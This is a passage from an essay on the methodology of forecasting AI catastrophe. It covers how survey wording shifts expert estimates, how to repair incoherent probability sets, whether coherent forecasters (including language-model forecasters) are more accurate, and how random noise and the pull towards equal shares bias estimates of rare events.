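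Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the questions about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered four specific jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Some may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have, despite the instructions, estimated when companies would actually replace their workers.

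The assumption about disruption can't plausibly explain the whole gap. In 2023 the chance of full automation was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, and a straight line gives about 15% by 2047. The chance that machines could do every task by 2047 was 50%. To bring that down to 15%, respondents would have to give a major disruption a 70% chance, even if it made full automation by 2047 impossible. Thinking about the hardest jobs seems a more promising explanation, since it brings to mind obstacles that a general question about tasks doesn't. AI Impacts could test this by giving a random half of respondents the question about occupations without the specific jobs.

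The format of the question also affected people's answers. Half of the respondents saw fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The others saw fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave a number of years for each. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 with fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues found that fixed years tended to produce later dates in earlier surveys too. They don't know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

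These gaps affect any dated estimate of catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI able to do everything humans can has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2060 if it arrives by 2047. The risk from that route alone depends on which question was used to forecast when such AI will arrive.

| Wording | Chance of arrival by 2047 | Risk of catastrophe by 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 50% | 5% |
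| Every occupation | About 15% | About 1.5% |

One answer is more than three times the other, a difference of 1.2 in log-odds, even though the forecaster's view of how dangerous AI is hasn't changed. Asking about fixed years instead of fixed probabilities makes a smaller difference. The estimated chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 is 50% with fixed probabilities and roughly 25% with fixed years, so the same 10% conditional risk would give an overall risk of 5% or 2.5%.

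The error gets much worse if someone treats the median as the AI's arrival date. With a risk of 0.5% for each year after arrival, the total risk by 2100 is 23% if the AI arrives in 2047 and zero if it arrives in 2116.

Comparisons over time are more reliable, because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical between surveys. The forecasts for both milestones moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Even the later of the two 2023 answers about tasks, 34 years, was earlier than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. Researchers evidently came to expect advanced AI sooner, although the surveys can't show whether they expect it in the 2040s or the next century.

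### Whether naming extinction raises the answer

Some AI researchers think the survey's questions about extinction create the alarm they seem to measure. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He declined to take part after reading the questions. He particularly objected to being told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, because almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, complaining that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

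Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. That is a good reason to ask, but it doesn't show that the question has no effect on the answer. AI Impacts also says that half of its respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction was mentioned even as an example. This is some evidence against the suspicion that people quit in protest, but the mention of extinction could still have influenced the estimates, since everyone who gave a probability of extinction had just read the word.

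The survey's results count against part of Dietterich's complaint. On average, respondents gave lower answers to the question that required them to assume high-level machine intelligence than to the questions about extinction or disempowerment, which didn't require that assumption. But the first question also listed good outcomes, which may have lowered the answers. If so, that would support his broader point that framing matters.

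Van Erven's remedy could backfire. Respondents gave higher answers when the question named loss of control as the mechanism than when it named no mechanism. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments in which mock jurors judged a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence. They gave the claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people who would also match. A detailed account of how AI might kill everyone could likewise make extinction easier to imagine, and so make it seem more likely.

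A survey need not ask for a probability. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, some expressing concern about AI and some expressing scepticism. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since these figures add up to 120%, at least 20% of the experts must have agreed with both. Those answers can be consistent, because a person can think that the public debate exaggerates a danger and still want researchers to work on it. But a survey with only one of these statements could have led to an alarming or a reassuring headline, depending on which statement it used.

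Field's statements still mention catastrophe, so they don't show what experts would say without a prompt. To find out, a survey would have to begin by asking respondents what they expect AI to do to the world in the long run, then count how many bring up extinction. This would measure how readily respondents think of extinction, though, and someone who never mentions it might still give it a 5% probability when asked.

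A control question could measure the effect of asking for a number. A researcher could ask a random half of respondents for the probability that an asteroid will cause human extinction by 2100, a risk that astronomers can estimate from past impacts. If the median answer is 1%, many people are probably using 1% to mean "hardly any chance", and they may mean the same when they answer 1% about AI.

### A protocol for testing wordings

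- **Interview before the survey.** Ask a few people from the target group to answer the draft questions while thinking aloud, as AI Impacts does. Interviewers will hear who takes "feasible" to mean "adopted", or who takes "extinction" to include a disaster with millions of survivors.
- **Assign wordings at random.** Write at least two descriptions that careful readers accept as the same event, and give each to several hundred people. AI Impacts had about 150 people per version in 2022, too few to tell a modest difference in means from chance.
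- **Use both number formats.** Let a random half answer in percent and the others as a number out of 10 million. Then show each person their answer in the other format, so that someone who wrote 2% also sees 200,000 in 10 million, and let them revise it. Keep both answers. If the survey gives examples of known risks, some groups should see a different list or none.
- **Publish the exact text.** Readers need every version of each question, the instructions and questions that came before it, and the result for each version before any averaging. Because Grace and colleagues reported these details, readers can see that only one of the two questions about automation told people to assume that science continues undisturbed.

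## Which of two conflicting numbers to trust

A forecaster estimates a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2070, a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if it does, and a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 overall. The first two estimates imply an overall chance of at least 5%, so at least one of the three is wrong. Anyone using the forecast still needs a single figure for the risk, and 2% and 5% could justify quite different policies.

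### Moving to the nearest coherent set

The usual way to repair incoherent estimates is to change them as little as possible to make them coherent. Richard Pettigrew calls this the principle of minimal mutilation in *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017). Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed the method in 2006. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2008) covers panels whose members contradict themselves or skip questions. Simple averaging works properly only if every expert is coherent and answers every question.

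A set of answers can be treated as a point in space, with one dimension for each question. The repair moves it to the nearest point that obeys the rules of probability. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) give an example in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*. Someone assigns 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% to four hypotheses, exactly one of which must be true. These add up to 120%, so the repair takes five percentage points off each, leaving 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. The distance moved, √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.10, measures how incoherent the original answers were.

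For the forecaster above, assume that the catastrophe can't happen without AGI by 2070, so that the overall risk must equal the product of the other two numbers. The nearest coherent set then has the values of *p* (AGI) and *q* (catastrophe if AGI arrives) that minimise

(*p* − 0.5)² + (*q* − 0.1)² + (*pq* − 0.02)².

The adjusted estimates are 49.8% for AGI, 8.8% for catastrophe if AGI arrives, and 4.4% for catastrophe overall. The original 2% estimate for catastrophe overall changes most because raising it by one point closes the gap by a full point, while lowering the 10% estimate for catastrophe given AGI by one point closes it by only half a point.

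If one measures the distance in log-odds instead, doubling the 2% counts as a large change, and the repaired overall risk is only 3.0%.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a third measure of incoherence, the arbitrage measure, which is the largest profit a trader can guarantee by moving prices in a market from the forecaster's probabilities to coherent ones. A trader who moves a price from *a* to *b* earns ln(*b*) − ln(*a*) dollars if the event happens and ln(1 − *b*) − ln(1 − *a*) if it doesn't, and a conditional bet is void if its condition fails. Here the coherent prices with the largest guaranteed profit are 49.0%, 6.5% and 3.2%, and they earn the trader about 0.7 cents whatever happens.

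The result also depends on how firmly the forecaster holds each answer. The fifth row of this table uses percentage points but counts a one-point change in the 2% as heavily as a five-point change in either of the other two numbers. In the last three rows, only one number changes.

| Repair | AGI | Catastrophe if AGI | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *None (original answers)* | 50% | 10% | 2% |
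| Nearest in percentage points | 49.8% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Nearest in log-odds | 43.9% | 6.9% | 3.0% |
| Largest guaranteed profit | 49.0% | 6.5% | 3.2% |
| Percentage points, 2% held more firmly | 49.5% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Change only the overall risk | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Change only the conditional risk | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| Change only the chance of AGI | 20% | 10% | 2% |

Every repaired row is coherent, and the overall risk ranges from 2% to 5%. Choosing between the rows requires judging which answer the forecaster had the best reasons for, and the three original numbers contain no information about that.

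All the repaired rows also imply that there is no risk without AGI by 2070. I assumed this to simplify the calculation, but the repair would set that risk to zero even without the assumption, because the nearest coherent set of numbers lies on the boundary of what is allowed. A forecaster who thinks the risk is 1% if AGI doesn't arrive by 2070 should have an overall risk of 5.5%, if the first two answers are right. It is better to ask forecasters for their risk without AGI, as a fourth number, than to let the repair set it to zero.

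When the rules involve only addition and subtraction, moving the estimates to the nearest coherent set in percentage points gives a unique result that is more accurate than the original, as Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*. That is why moving 10% and 6% to 8% in the first section improved the total score in every outcome. This improvement isn't guaranteed when the rules involve multiplication. If AGI arrives and no catastrophe follows, repairing our forecaster's answers in percentage points slightly increases their total squared error, from 0.2604 to 0.2618.

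Anyone combining a panel's answers also has to decide whether to repair them before or after averaging. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines two flu experts, Amira and Benito. Amira gives a pandemic in a certain year 50% and no pandemic 10%, while Benito gives 20% and 60%. One repair adds the same number of points to both of a person's answers so that they total 100%. Amira's chance of a pandemic becomes 70% and Benito's 30%, which average 50%, the same as averaging first. Another repair scales each person's answers up in proportion. Amira's figure then becomes 83% and Benito's 25%, which average 54%, but averaging first still gives 50%.

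### Whether coherent people are more accurate

If coherent forecasters tend to be right, a panel should give their answers more weight. A common formula weights each person's answers by *e* to the power −*βd*, where *d* is the distance between their answers and the nearest coherent set of answers, and *β* sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows.

In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski, Olson and colleagues report that repairing and weighting answers in this general way improved on a simple average by up to 30%. They tested 58 psychology students on 60 topics. For each topic, the students rated four related statements, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Thirty students saw the related statements separated by all the other topics, and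 28 saw them together.

Collins and colleagues reanalysed these answers to separate the effect of weighting from that of repair. Weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4% compared with an equal-weighted average of repaired answers. It worked best when the related statements were far apart. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will answer 100%, 0%, 0% and 100% without thinking about probability, even if the statements are an hour apart. Someone who is guessing will have forgotten the earlier guess and may contradict it. But when the statements appear together, a person who knows the rules of probability can give coherent answers without knowing anything about the moon landing.

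Collins and colleagues also reanalysed a task in which 2,858 people judged probabilities about two species of turtle on an imaginary island. Participants had enough information to calculate the right answers with Bayes' theorem, so accuracy depended mostly on reasoning coherently. Weighting participants by coherence cut the error by up to 38.0%. But four participants answered 50% to every question, and their answers were perfectly coherent but off by about 25 points on average. In large groups with severe weighting, people like them made the result worse.

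Coherence on some questions was a weaker sign of accuracy on others. On the general-knowledge task, weighting students by their coherence on the other 59 topics barely helped when related statements appeared together. This weighting helped more on the turtle task, where every question required the same skill. A forecaster who is coherent about elections may therefore deserve little extra trust on AI.

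The gains from repair can be misleading too. Mandel and colleagues asked 50 British intelligence analysts which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to, and compared their answers with probabilities calculated from the evidence. Repairing the answers so that they added up to 100% cut the average error from 23 points to 15, a 35% reduction, and averaging the repaired answers across analysts brought the reduction to 61%. But repair cut the error of randomly generated numbers by about the same proportion, from 33 points to 21. It mostly corrected the total, which was far too high in both the analysts' answers and the random numbers.

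Skilled forecasters seem to be fairly coherent. In two surveys reported in *How generalizable is good judgment?* (2017), Mellers, Baker and colleagues gave reasoning problems to superforecasters (173 in the first survey and 67 in the second), ordinary participants in the same tournaments, and undergraduates. One problem gave the rate of breast cancer and the accuracy of a test, and asked for the chance that a woman with a positive result has the disease (about 8%). The superforecasters matched or beat both other groups on coherence. But superforecasters also tend to be more intelligent and more motivated than other forecasters, and either trait could explain both their coherence and their accuracy.

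Mellers and colleagues report that most earlier studies found only weak links between the two. Collins and colleagues reply that some of those studies were too small to detect a link and used a measure of incoherence that let errors in opposite directions cancel out.

### Language models as a test case

Language models can answer thousands of related questions, and researchers can check their forecasts against events. Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, with questions that resolved between May and August 2024. They asked each question separately and applied ten coherence checks. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

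The table gives the correlation between the arbitrage measure and the Brier score. A positive number means that the more coherent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Prediction-site questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule, two events | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Product rule, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Narrower event against broader one | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Same question in other words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
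| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The product rule, which underlies the comparison of chains with direct estimates, did best. The law of total probability did badly, although a different measure of incoherence raised its correlation on the prediction-site questions to 0.77. With so few forecasters, these figures are uncertain, and much stronger models have since replaced all eight. Better models may also simply be better at everything, including coherence. (Their error rate on a test of college-level knowledge also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38.)

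Paleka and colleagues then tried to make GPT-4o mini's forecasts coherent. They generated related questions, adjusted the model's answers to be consistent with each other, and used the adjusted answer to the original question as the new forecast. The forecasts became more coherent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks, and they didn't reliably become more accurate.

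The guarantee about repair covers the total error across all the related questions, so the error on the question that matters can still grow. If a model correctly gives an event 10% but gives its opposite 70%, the arbitrage repair raises the 10% to about 18%. This improves the answer about the opposite but worsens the forecast people wanted.

### Why short-range results may not carry over

Both explanations of why coherence predicts accuracy are weaker for AI catastrophe. On the moon-landing questions, coherence helped identify the people who already knew the answer, but nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. On the turtle task, correct reasoning led to the right answer because the information was complete, whereas people estimating the risk of AI catastrophe have incomplete information.

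Coherence is also a poor clue when people can produce it by calculation, as most of Good Judgment's superforecasters apparently did. To make it more informative, a survey would have to place the direct question far from the questions about the steps, as in the first moon-landing experiment.

Accuracy scores are also a poor measure of skill with rare events. On average, a forecaster who says *f* when the correct probability is *t* adds (*f* − *t*)² to their Brier score. Saying 60% when the correct probability is 50% adds 0.01. Saying 0.1% when it is 1%, a tenfold error, adds only 0.00008. So a forecaster could have an excellent record on elections and wars while being wrong by a factor of ten about every rare event.

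Both measures of incoherence barely register large relative errors in small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI, a 1% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, and a 0.05% chance of catastrophe overall, which is a tenth of what the first two answers require. With *β* = 5, the value that Mandel and colleagues used, this forecaster would get 98% of the weight of a perfectly coherent one. Paleka and colleagues count an arbitrage profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, and this forecaster's is only 0.002. Even the forecaster with 2% overall would pass, at 0.007. Anyone who wants to weight estimates of catastrophe by coherence would do better to base the weights on differences in log-odds.

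Practice is the other big difference. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, argue that people learn to give accurate probabilities when they get regular feedback and pay attention to it. Weather forecasters do both, and their probabilities are accurate. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week but have little reason to study them, and in one experiment they judged the odds no better than anyone else. Forecasts about the far future get no feedback, and Wright and colleagues conclude that we can only make sure such judgments are coherent.

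### Whether breaking a question into parts helps

In simple cases, the decomposed estimate deserves more trust. Few people can guess the chance of drawing two aces in a row from a pack of cards, but most can work out 4/52 and 3/51 and multiply them on a calculator to get 0.45%. Many forecasters assume that the decomposed estimate deserves more trust in general because it takes more work.

The experimental evidence on forecasts is thin and not very encouraging. Wright and colleagues describe a 1988 study in which they calculated the probabilities of combined events from people's answers about the parts. The calculated figures were no better calibrated than people's direct judgments, meaning they were no closer to how often such events happened. People whose answers were more coherent weren't significantly better calibrated either. One possible reason is that the researchers didn't divide the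 questions the way people thought about them, so the parts were no easier to judge than the whole.

The study of intelligence analysts shows that dividing a question can make the answers less coherent. When asked whether a detained man was from a friendly or a hostile tribe, analysts gave two probabilities that added up to about 100%, as they should. When they considered the four tribes separately, their probabilities added up to 154% in one group of analysts and 177% in the other.

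The second group used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique that breaks the problem down further by comparing every piece of evidence with every hypothesis. These analysts were much better at recognising which evidence was useful. The correlation between their ratings and its actual usefulness was 0.68, against 0.17 in the other group. But their final probabilities were no more accurate. Their average error was 26 points, against 21 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

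Calculating the combination avoids that problem but passes on any error in the parts. Suppose a chain has six steps, each typically wrong by a factor of 1.3. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.9. If they all go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 4.8. Decomposition is worthwhile if a direct guess would be further off than the product. That depends on how much the forecaster knows about the parts and on whether the chain has the faults described earlier.

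A forecaster can base the probability that someone will build advanced AI partly on trends in computing power and test results. There is no comparable record for whether an AI that caused serious damage would go on to disempower humanity. I would therefore give the decomposed estimate more weight for the early steps than for the later ones, where it may be no better than the direct estimate. Wright and colleagues suggest letting people divide the problem however they prefer, or judge it as a whole if that comes more naturally.

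### When the answers are ranges

Some forecasters would reject the choice between 2% and 5%, because they never meant either number to be exact. People's probability estimates vary even when nothing has changed. Mellers and colleagues describe a 1998 study in which 27 doctors estimated the chance of heart failure for a series of patients, five of whom appeared twice. In 38% of cases, a doctor's two estimates for the same patient differed by more than ten points. A forecaster with no medical tests to rely on could easily vary as much, so a mismatch between two answers may reflect honest imprecision.

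The fair response is to ask for the lowest and highest reasonable values for each answer. The answers then conflict only if no combination of values within those ranges is coherent.

| Comparison | Single numbers conflict if | Ranges conflict if |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow and broad event | The narrow event is more probable | The lowest value for the narrow event exceeds the highest for the broad one |
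| Event and its opposite | They don't add up to 100% | The lowest values total more than 100%, or the highest less |
| Separate causes that cover the whole | Their sum differs from the whole | The range for the whole misses the range of possible sums |
| Chain and direct estimate | The product differs from the direct estimate | The direct range misses the range of possible products |

Our forecaster might put the chance of AGI at 40–60%, the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives at 5–15%, and the overall chance of catastrophe at 1–4%. The first two ranges imply an overall chance of at least 0.4 × 5% = 2%. The forecaster's overall range extends to 4%, so the answers no longer conflict. They would still conflict if that range were 0.5–1.5%.

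Ranges can pass this test and still need narrowing. In the first version, an overall risk between 1% and 2% is impossible, so that range should narrow to 2–4%. The top of the conditional risk range must also fall to 10%, because AGI has at least a 40% chance and the overall risk is at most 4%. The forecaster should either accept 5–10% for the conditional risk or say which of the other ranges was too narrow.

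The bets in the first section change in a similar way. A person who puts the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI at 5–15% would pay at most $5 for a ticket worth $100 if it happens, and would sell one for no less than $15. If they put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause at 4–9%, they would sell a $100 ticket on that for no less than $9. A bookmaker who sells them the first ticket for $5 and buys the second for $9 spends a net $4 with no guaranteed profit, so this is no longer a Dutch book.

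Ranges make conflicts harder to detect. A forecaster who answers 0–100% to everything can never fail a coherence test. Long chains of estimates have a milder version of this problem, because six steps of 40–70% allow any product from 0.4% to 12%. That is the right range if the forecaster treats 40% and 70% as firm limits, or thinks all six steps could be too high or too low together. If the ranges express ordinary uncertainty and the errors are independent, the six values are very unlikely to all fall at the same end, and a range of about 1% to 4% is more reasonable. A checker should therefore ask what the ends of the ranges mean.

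Modest ranges can account for our forecaster's 2%, but not for the largest conflicts in the published data. AI expert 9 gave an overall estimate of 15%, but this person's six steps would have to be 1.8 times as high on average for their product to reach it. The college graduates put the chance of extinction at 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another. A range covering both figures would be too wide to guide any decision.

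## Whether the inconsistencies lean towards alarm or reassurance

The conflicts between published estimates don't all point the same way. This table lists the main conflicts, which answer was higher in each, and the most likely explanation other than a wish to alarm or reassure.

| Comparison | Higher answer | Likely innocent explanation | Within-person data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Froolow's survey: direct estimate against six steps | Direct estimate, by +2.6 on average | Steps leave out routes, or people condition poorly | Yes |
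| Good Judgment's first round: overall figure against six steps | Direct estimate for three people, product for one, neither for the rest | Misreading, rounding | Yes |
| Garfinkel and Kokotajlo as reviewers: direct view against six steps | Direct view | People with no gap had less reason to comment | Yes |
| XPT superforecasters: extinction from any cause against the sum of causes | The whole (1% against 0.47%) | Medians of skewed answers don't add up | No, medians |
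| XPT: overall risk against the minimum from conditional answers | The minimum, but only under a looser definition of AGI | Different definitions | No, medians |
| XPT: very fast growth by 2070 against 2100 | The earlier deadline | The phrase "transformative AI" | No, medians |
| Graduates: percentages against "1 in X" | Percentages (2% against 1 in 30 million for AI) | Format and examples | No, medians |
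| AI researchers: loss of control against AI advances in general | The narrower event (19.4% against 16.2%) | A more vivid story, or misreading | No, random groups |
| AI researchers: extinction or disempowerment against any "extremely bad" outcome | The narrower event (16.2% against 9.0%) | The second question also listed good outcomes | No, means |
| AI researchers: machines able to do all tasks against all occupations | Tasks, which come 69 years earlier | Thinking about the hardest jobs | No, random groups |

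Counting the rows wouldn't settle whether the inconsistencies lean towards alarm or reassurance, because the ten rows come from only five projects. The three rows with within-person data also all use versions of Carlsmith's argument.

### Why a higher number isn't yet alarmism

A positive signed gap doesn't show which answer is wrong. A forecaster might give a direct estimate of 15% and a chain of steps that multiplies to 5%. The direct estimate is alarmist if the correct figure is 4%, but the chain is falsely reassuring if the correct figure is 20%.

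Nobody can compare the estimates with the truth, so we have to look for a lean by working out which answers a particular pressure would move. Other people will quote the overall figure, so someone who wants to look worried has more reason to raise it than to raise the third step of a chain, and someone afraid of sounding alarmist has more reason to lower the overall figure. But before attributing a gap to a motive, we need to know how large a gap to expect from people who have none.

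### Random error doesn't average out

When the correct answer is near 0%, careless answers are too high more often than too low, because there is much more room for error above it than below.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, turn this into a simple model. A person judges how likely an event is by counting the cases they remember, but misreads each memory with some probability *d*. An event with a correct probability of *p* then gets an average answer of

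(1 − *d*) × *p* + *d* × (1 − *p*) = (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*.

If ten of a person's 10,000 memories contain the event, its correct probability is 0.1%. When *d* is 5%, the person misreads about 500 of the other 9,990 memories as containing the event and misses perhaps one of the ten. The person therefore counts about 509 and answers 5.1%, about fifty times the correct probability. The same rate of misreading lowers a probability of 99.9% to 94.9%, and a probability of 50% is the only one that stays the same.

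The same model explains why parts can add up to more than the whole. Each answer has its own error, so if someone judges *n* mutually exclusive parts separately, the total exceeds their answer for the whole by (*n* − 1)*d* on average. For five causes of extinction and a *d* of 5%, the excess is 20 percentage points. The probabilities of an event and its opposite still add up to 100% on average, because the error raises one by as much as it lowers the other. Noise alone could therefore make a panel fail the check on parts while passing the complement check.

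Costello and Watts tested the model on students' judgments of Irish weather. In one experiment, 83 students gave the probabilities of events such as "cloudy", "cold", "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". In 49% of cases they rated the combination with "and" above one of its parts. But the model predicts that the errors cancel in the sum

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B),

which should be zero. The average was 0.66 on a scale of 100 points. In a second experiment, with 66 students, this sum averaged −3.9, which is less impressive, but other combinations matched the theory closely. Four that should have left one dose of error averaged 25 points, and two that should have left two doses averaged 51. This suggests that *d* was about 25%. Students with a higher *d* also committed more conjunction fallacies.

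With a *d* of 25%, the average answer for an event with a 0.1% probability would be about 25%. Applying that figure to AI forecasters would be rash, because they have usually thought harder about their answers than students working through a long list of weather questions, and they have no memories of AI catastrophes to misread.

### Judging from imagined futures

A second model doesn't need memories. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, suppose that people recall or imagine a few cases, count how many contain the event, and then correct for having so few. Someone who has seen one throw at a coconut, and saw it hit, shouldn't conclude that every throw will hit. If *S* of *N* cases contain the event, the person's answer is

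(*S* + *β*) / (*N* + 2*β*),

where *β* sets the strength of the correction. To find a realistic value, Zhu and colleagues looked at how often people use phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" in English, and which probabilities the phrases stand for. The best fit was 0.27. With that value, a person who imagines five futures, none of which ends in catastrophe, gives catastrophe a probability of 0.27/5.54, or 4.9%. If one of the five ends in catastrophe, the answer is 23%.

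On average, this gives the same answers as the misreading model, with *d* equal to *β*/(*N* + 2*β*). But here the distortion comes from a sensible correction, which makes estimates somewhat less coherent but more accurate if *β* suits the subject. The correction moves estimates towards 50%, which is more appropriate for questions about coconuts than for questions about human extinction.

The two models differ in how answers spread around the average. In one, if people judge a very rare event by recalling ten cases and misread each with a probability of 5%, about 60% of them find no sign of the event and answer 0%, and the rest answer 10% or more. The median is then 0%, although the mean is about 5%. In the other, the Bayesian sampler, nobody can answer less than *d*, so the median is too high as well as the mean. If a survey publishes only a mean or only a median, readers can't tell which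 pattern the answers follow.

### What noise does to a chain

Costello and Watts's original model covers only unconditional probabilities, but a chain needs conditional ones. Zhu and colleagues compare two ways to extend it. In a later version of the misreading model, a person divides the number of memories that contain both events by the number that contain the condition, making errors in both counts. In the Bayesian sampler, the person imagines only cases in which the condition holds, so a conditional answer moves towards 50% just as any other does. In Zhu and colleagues' two experiments on conditional judgments, the sampler matched the average answers better than the misreading model did.

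For forecasts of AI risk, the choice between the misreading model and the sampler makes little difference. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, catastrophe has a 10% chance if it does, and there is no risk without it, so the correct overall risk is 5%. With a *d* of 5%, both models predict an average direct answer of 9.5%. Multiplying the two average step answers gives 6.8% in the misreading model and 7.0% in the sampler.

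The sampler's rule also works for longer chains, if the errors in different steps are independent.

| Correct step probabilities | Correct risk | Average direct answer | Product of average step answers | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six | 5.1% | 9.6% | 4.7% | +0.8 |
| Four steps at 10% | 0.01% | 5.0% | 0.04% | +4.9 |
| Five steps at 95% | 77% | 75% | 61% | +0.6 |

The gap is positive in every row, and some algebra shows that it has to be. For two steps with correct probabilities *p* and *q*, the average direct answer minus the product of the average step answers is

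*d*(1 − *d*) + 2*d*(1 − 2*d*)*pq* − *d*(1 − 2*d*)(*p* + *q*).

This is at least *d*² for any *p* and *q*, as long as *d* is below 50%. The same argument applies to more steps. People who make only random errors will therefore tend to give direct estimates above the product of their steps. One would expect the plus signs in the first three rows of the opening table even from forecasters with no wish to alarm anyone.

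Either answer can be further off, depending on the steps. With Carlsmith's numbers, the chain is nearly right and the direct answer is almost double the correct figure. With five steps at 95% each, the chain is much too low, while the direct answer is nearly right.

Noise could explain a gap as large as the one in Froolow's survey, where direct estimates averaged 23.2% and the products of respondents' own step estimates averaged 2.3%. If each of six steps had a correct probability of 56% and *d* were about 21%, the model would produce both figures, and the correct risk would be 3%. This is only a rough fit, because Froolow's averages are geometric means of odds and the model predicts arithmetic means. A chain that leaves out most routes to catastrophe would explain the gap just as well, and the direct estimate would then be the better one.

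### Small answers can also be too small

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) explain in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* why these models don't imply that a small estimate is probably too high. Earlier researchers had found underconfidence when they grouped judgments by the correct probability and overconfidence when they grouped them by the stated probability. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data. They then reproduced the pattern with a model that adds random error to people's true judgments.

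Suppose half of all risks are 1% and half are 10%, and a forecaster mixes the two up one time in five. The forecaster's average answer for the 1% risks is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, which is too high. The same errors make the forecaster's answers of 1% too low, because the risks given that answer have an average probability of 2.8%.

With AI catastrophe, people can start only from the estimates, because they can't see the correct probability. A journalist who picks out the lowest estimates in a survey will tend to pick those with the largest downward errors, and the reverse is true for the highest.

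### The pull towards equal shares

People who know little about a question often begin by giving each possible answer the same probability. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) that people then adjust these probabilities too little. In their five studies, the bias towards equal probabilities weakened as people learned more about the subject, but it affected even leading experts in decision analysis.

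The wording of a question can change how many answers it suggests. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two answers, yes and no. "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven, one for each day. In a 2003 experiment by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, people read part of a recommendation letter and judged the candidate's chance of getting a job. The median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested a field of rival candidates. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the original studies with 603 Americans. They found a weaker effect in most of the judgments, but no consistent effect in one judgment or in a study of choices between gambles.

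*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* presents a model in which a judgment is a weighted combination of the support for an event and a prior belief. If the prior gives equal shares to *n* options and has a weight of *w*, the answer is

(1 − *w*)*s* + *w*/*n*,

where *s* is what the person would say without the pull. With a weight of 10%, someone whose unbiased answer is 1% says 5.9% when there are two options, 2.9% when there are five and 1.4% when there are twenty. With two options the formula is the same as the noise formula with a *d* of 5%, so it also puts direct estimates above chains of yes-or-no steps.

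This pull towards equal shares could explain why the AI researchers' mean answer was 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment but 9.0% for "extremely bad", which was one of five options. If both questions were about the same event, which is only roughly true, a 24% weight on equal shares and an unbiased answer of 5.5% would produce both means.

The four accounts make these predictions:

| Source of error | Rare events | Parts judged separately | Chains |
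|---|---|---|---|
| Misread memories | Average too high | Sum exceeds the whole by (*n* − 1)*d* | Direct estimate above the product |
| Bayesian sampler | Average too high, and no answer below *d* | The same on average | Direct estimate above the product |
| Random error, with answers picked for being low | Too low | A low sum is probably too low | A low product is probably too low |
| Pull towards equal shares | Too high, most of all with two options | Sum exceeds the whole if each part is a yes-or-no question | Direct estimate above the product if each step is a yes-or-no question |

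### Where noise fails to fit

Noise correctly predicts the direction of the inconsistencies in chains, but not in the XPT's causes of extinction. The superforecasters' estimates for five causes added up to less than half of their figure for extinction from any cause, whereas noise should have made the sum larger than that figure. Their median for natural pathogens was 0.0018%, which nobody would reach by imagining a few dozen futures and counting the bad ones. They must have estimated such risks another way, perhaps from historical records.

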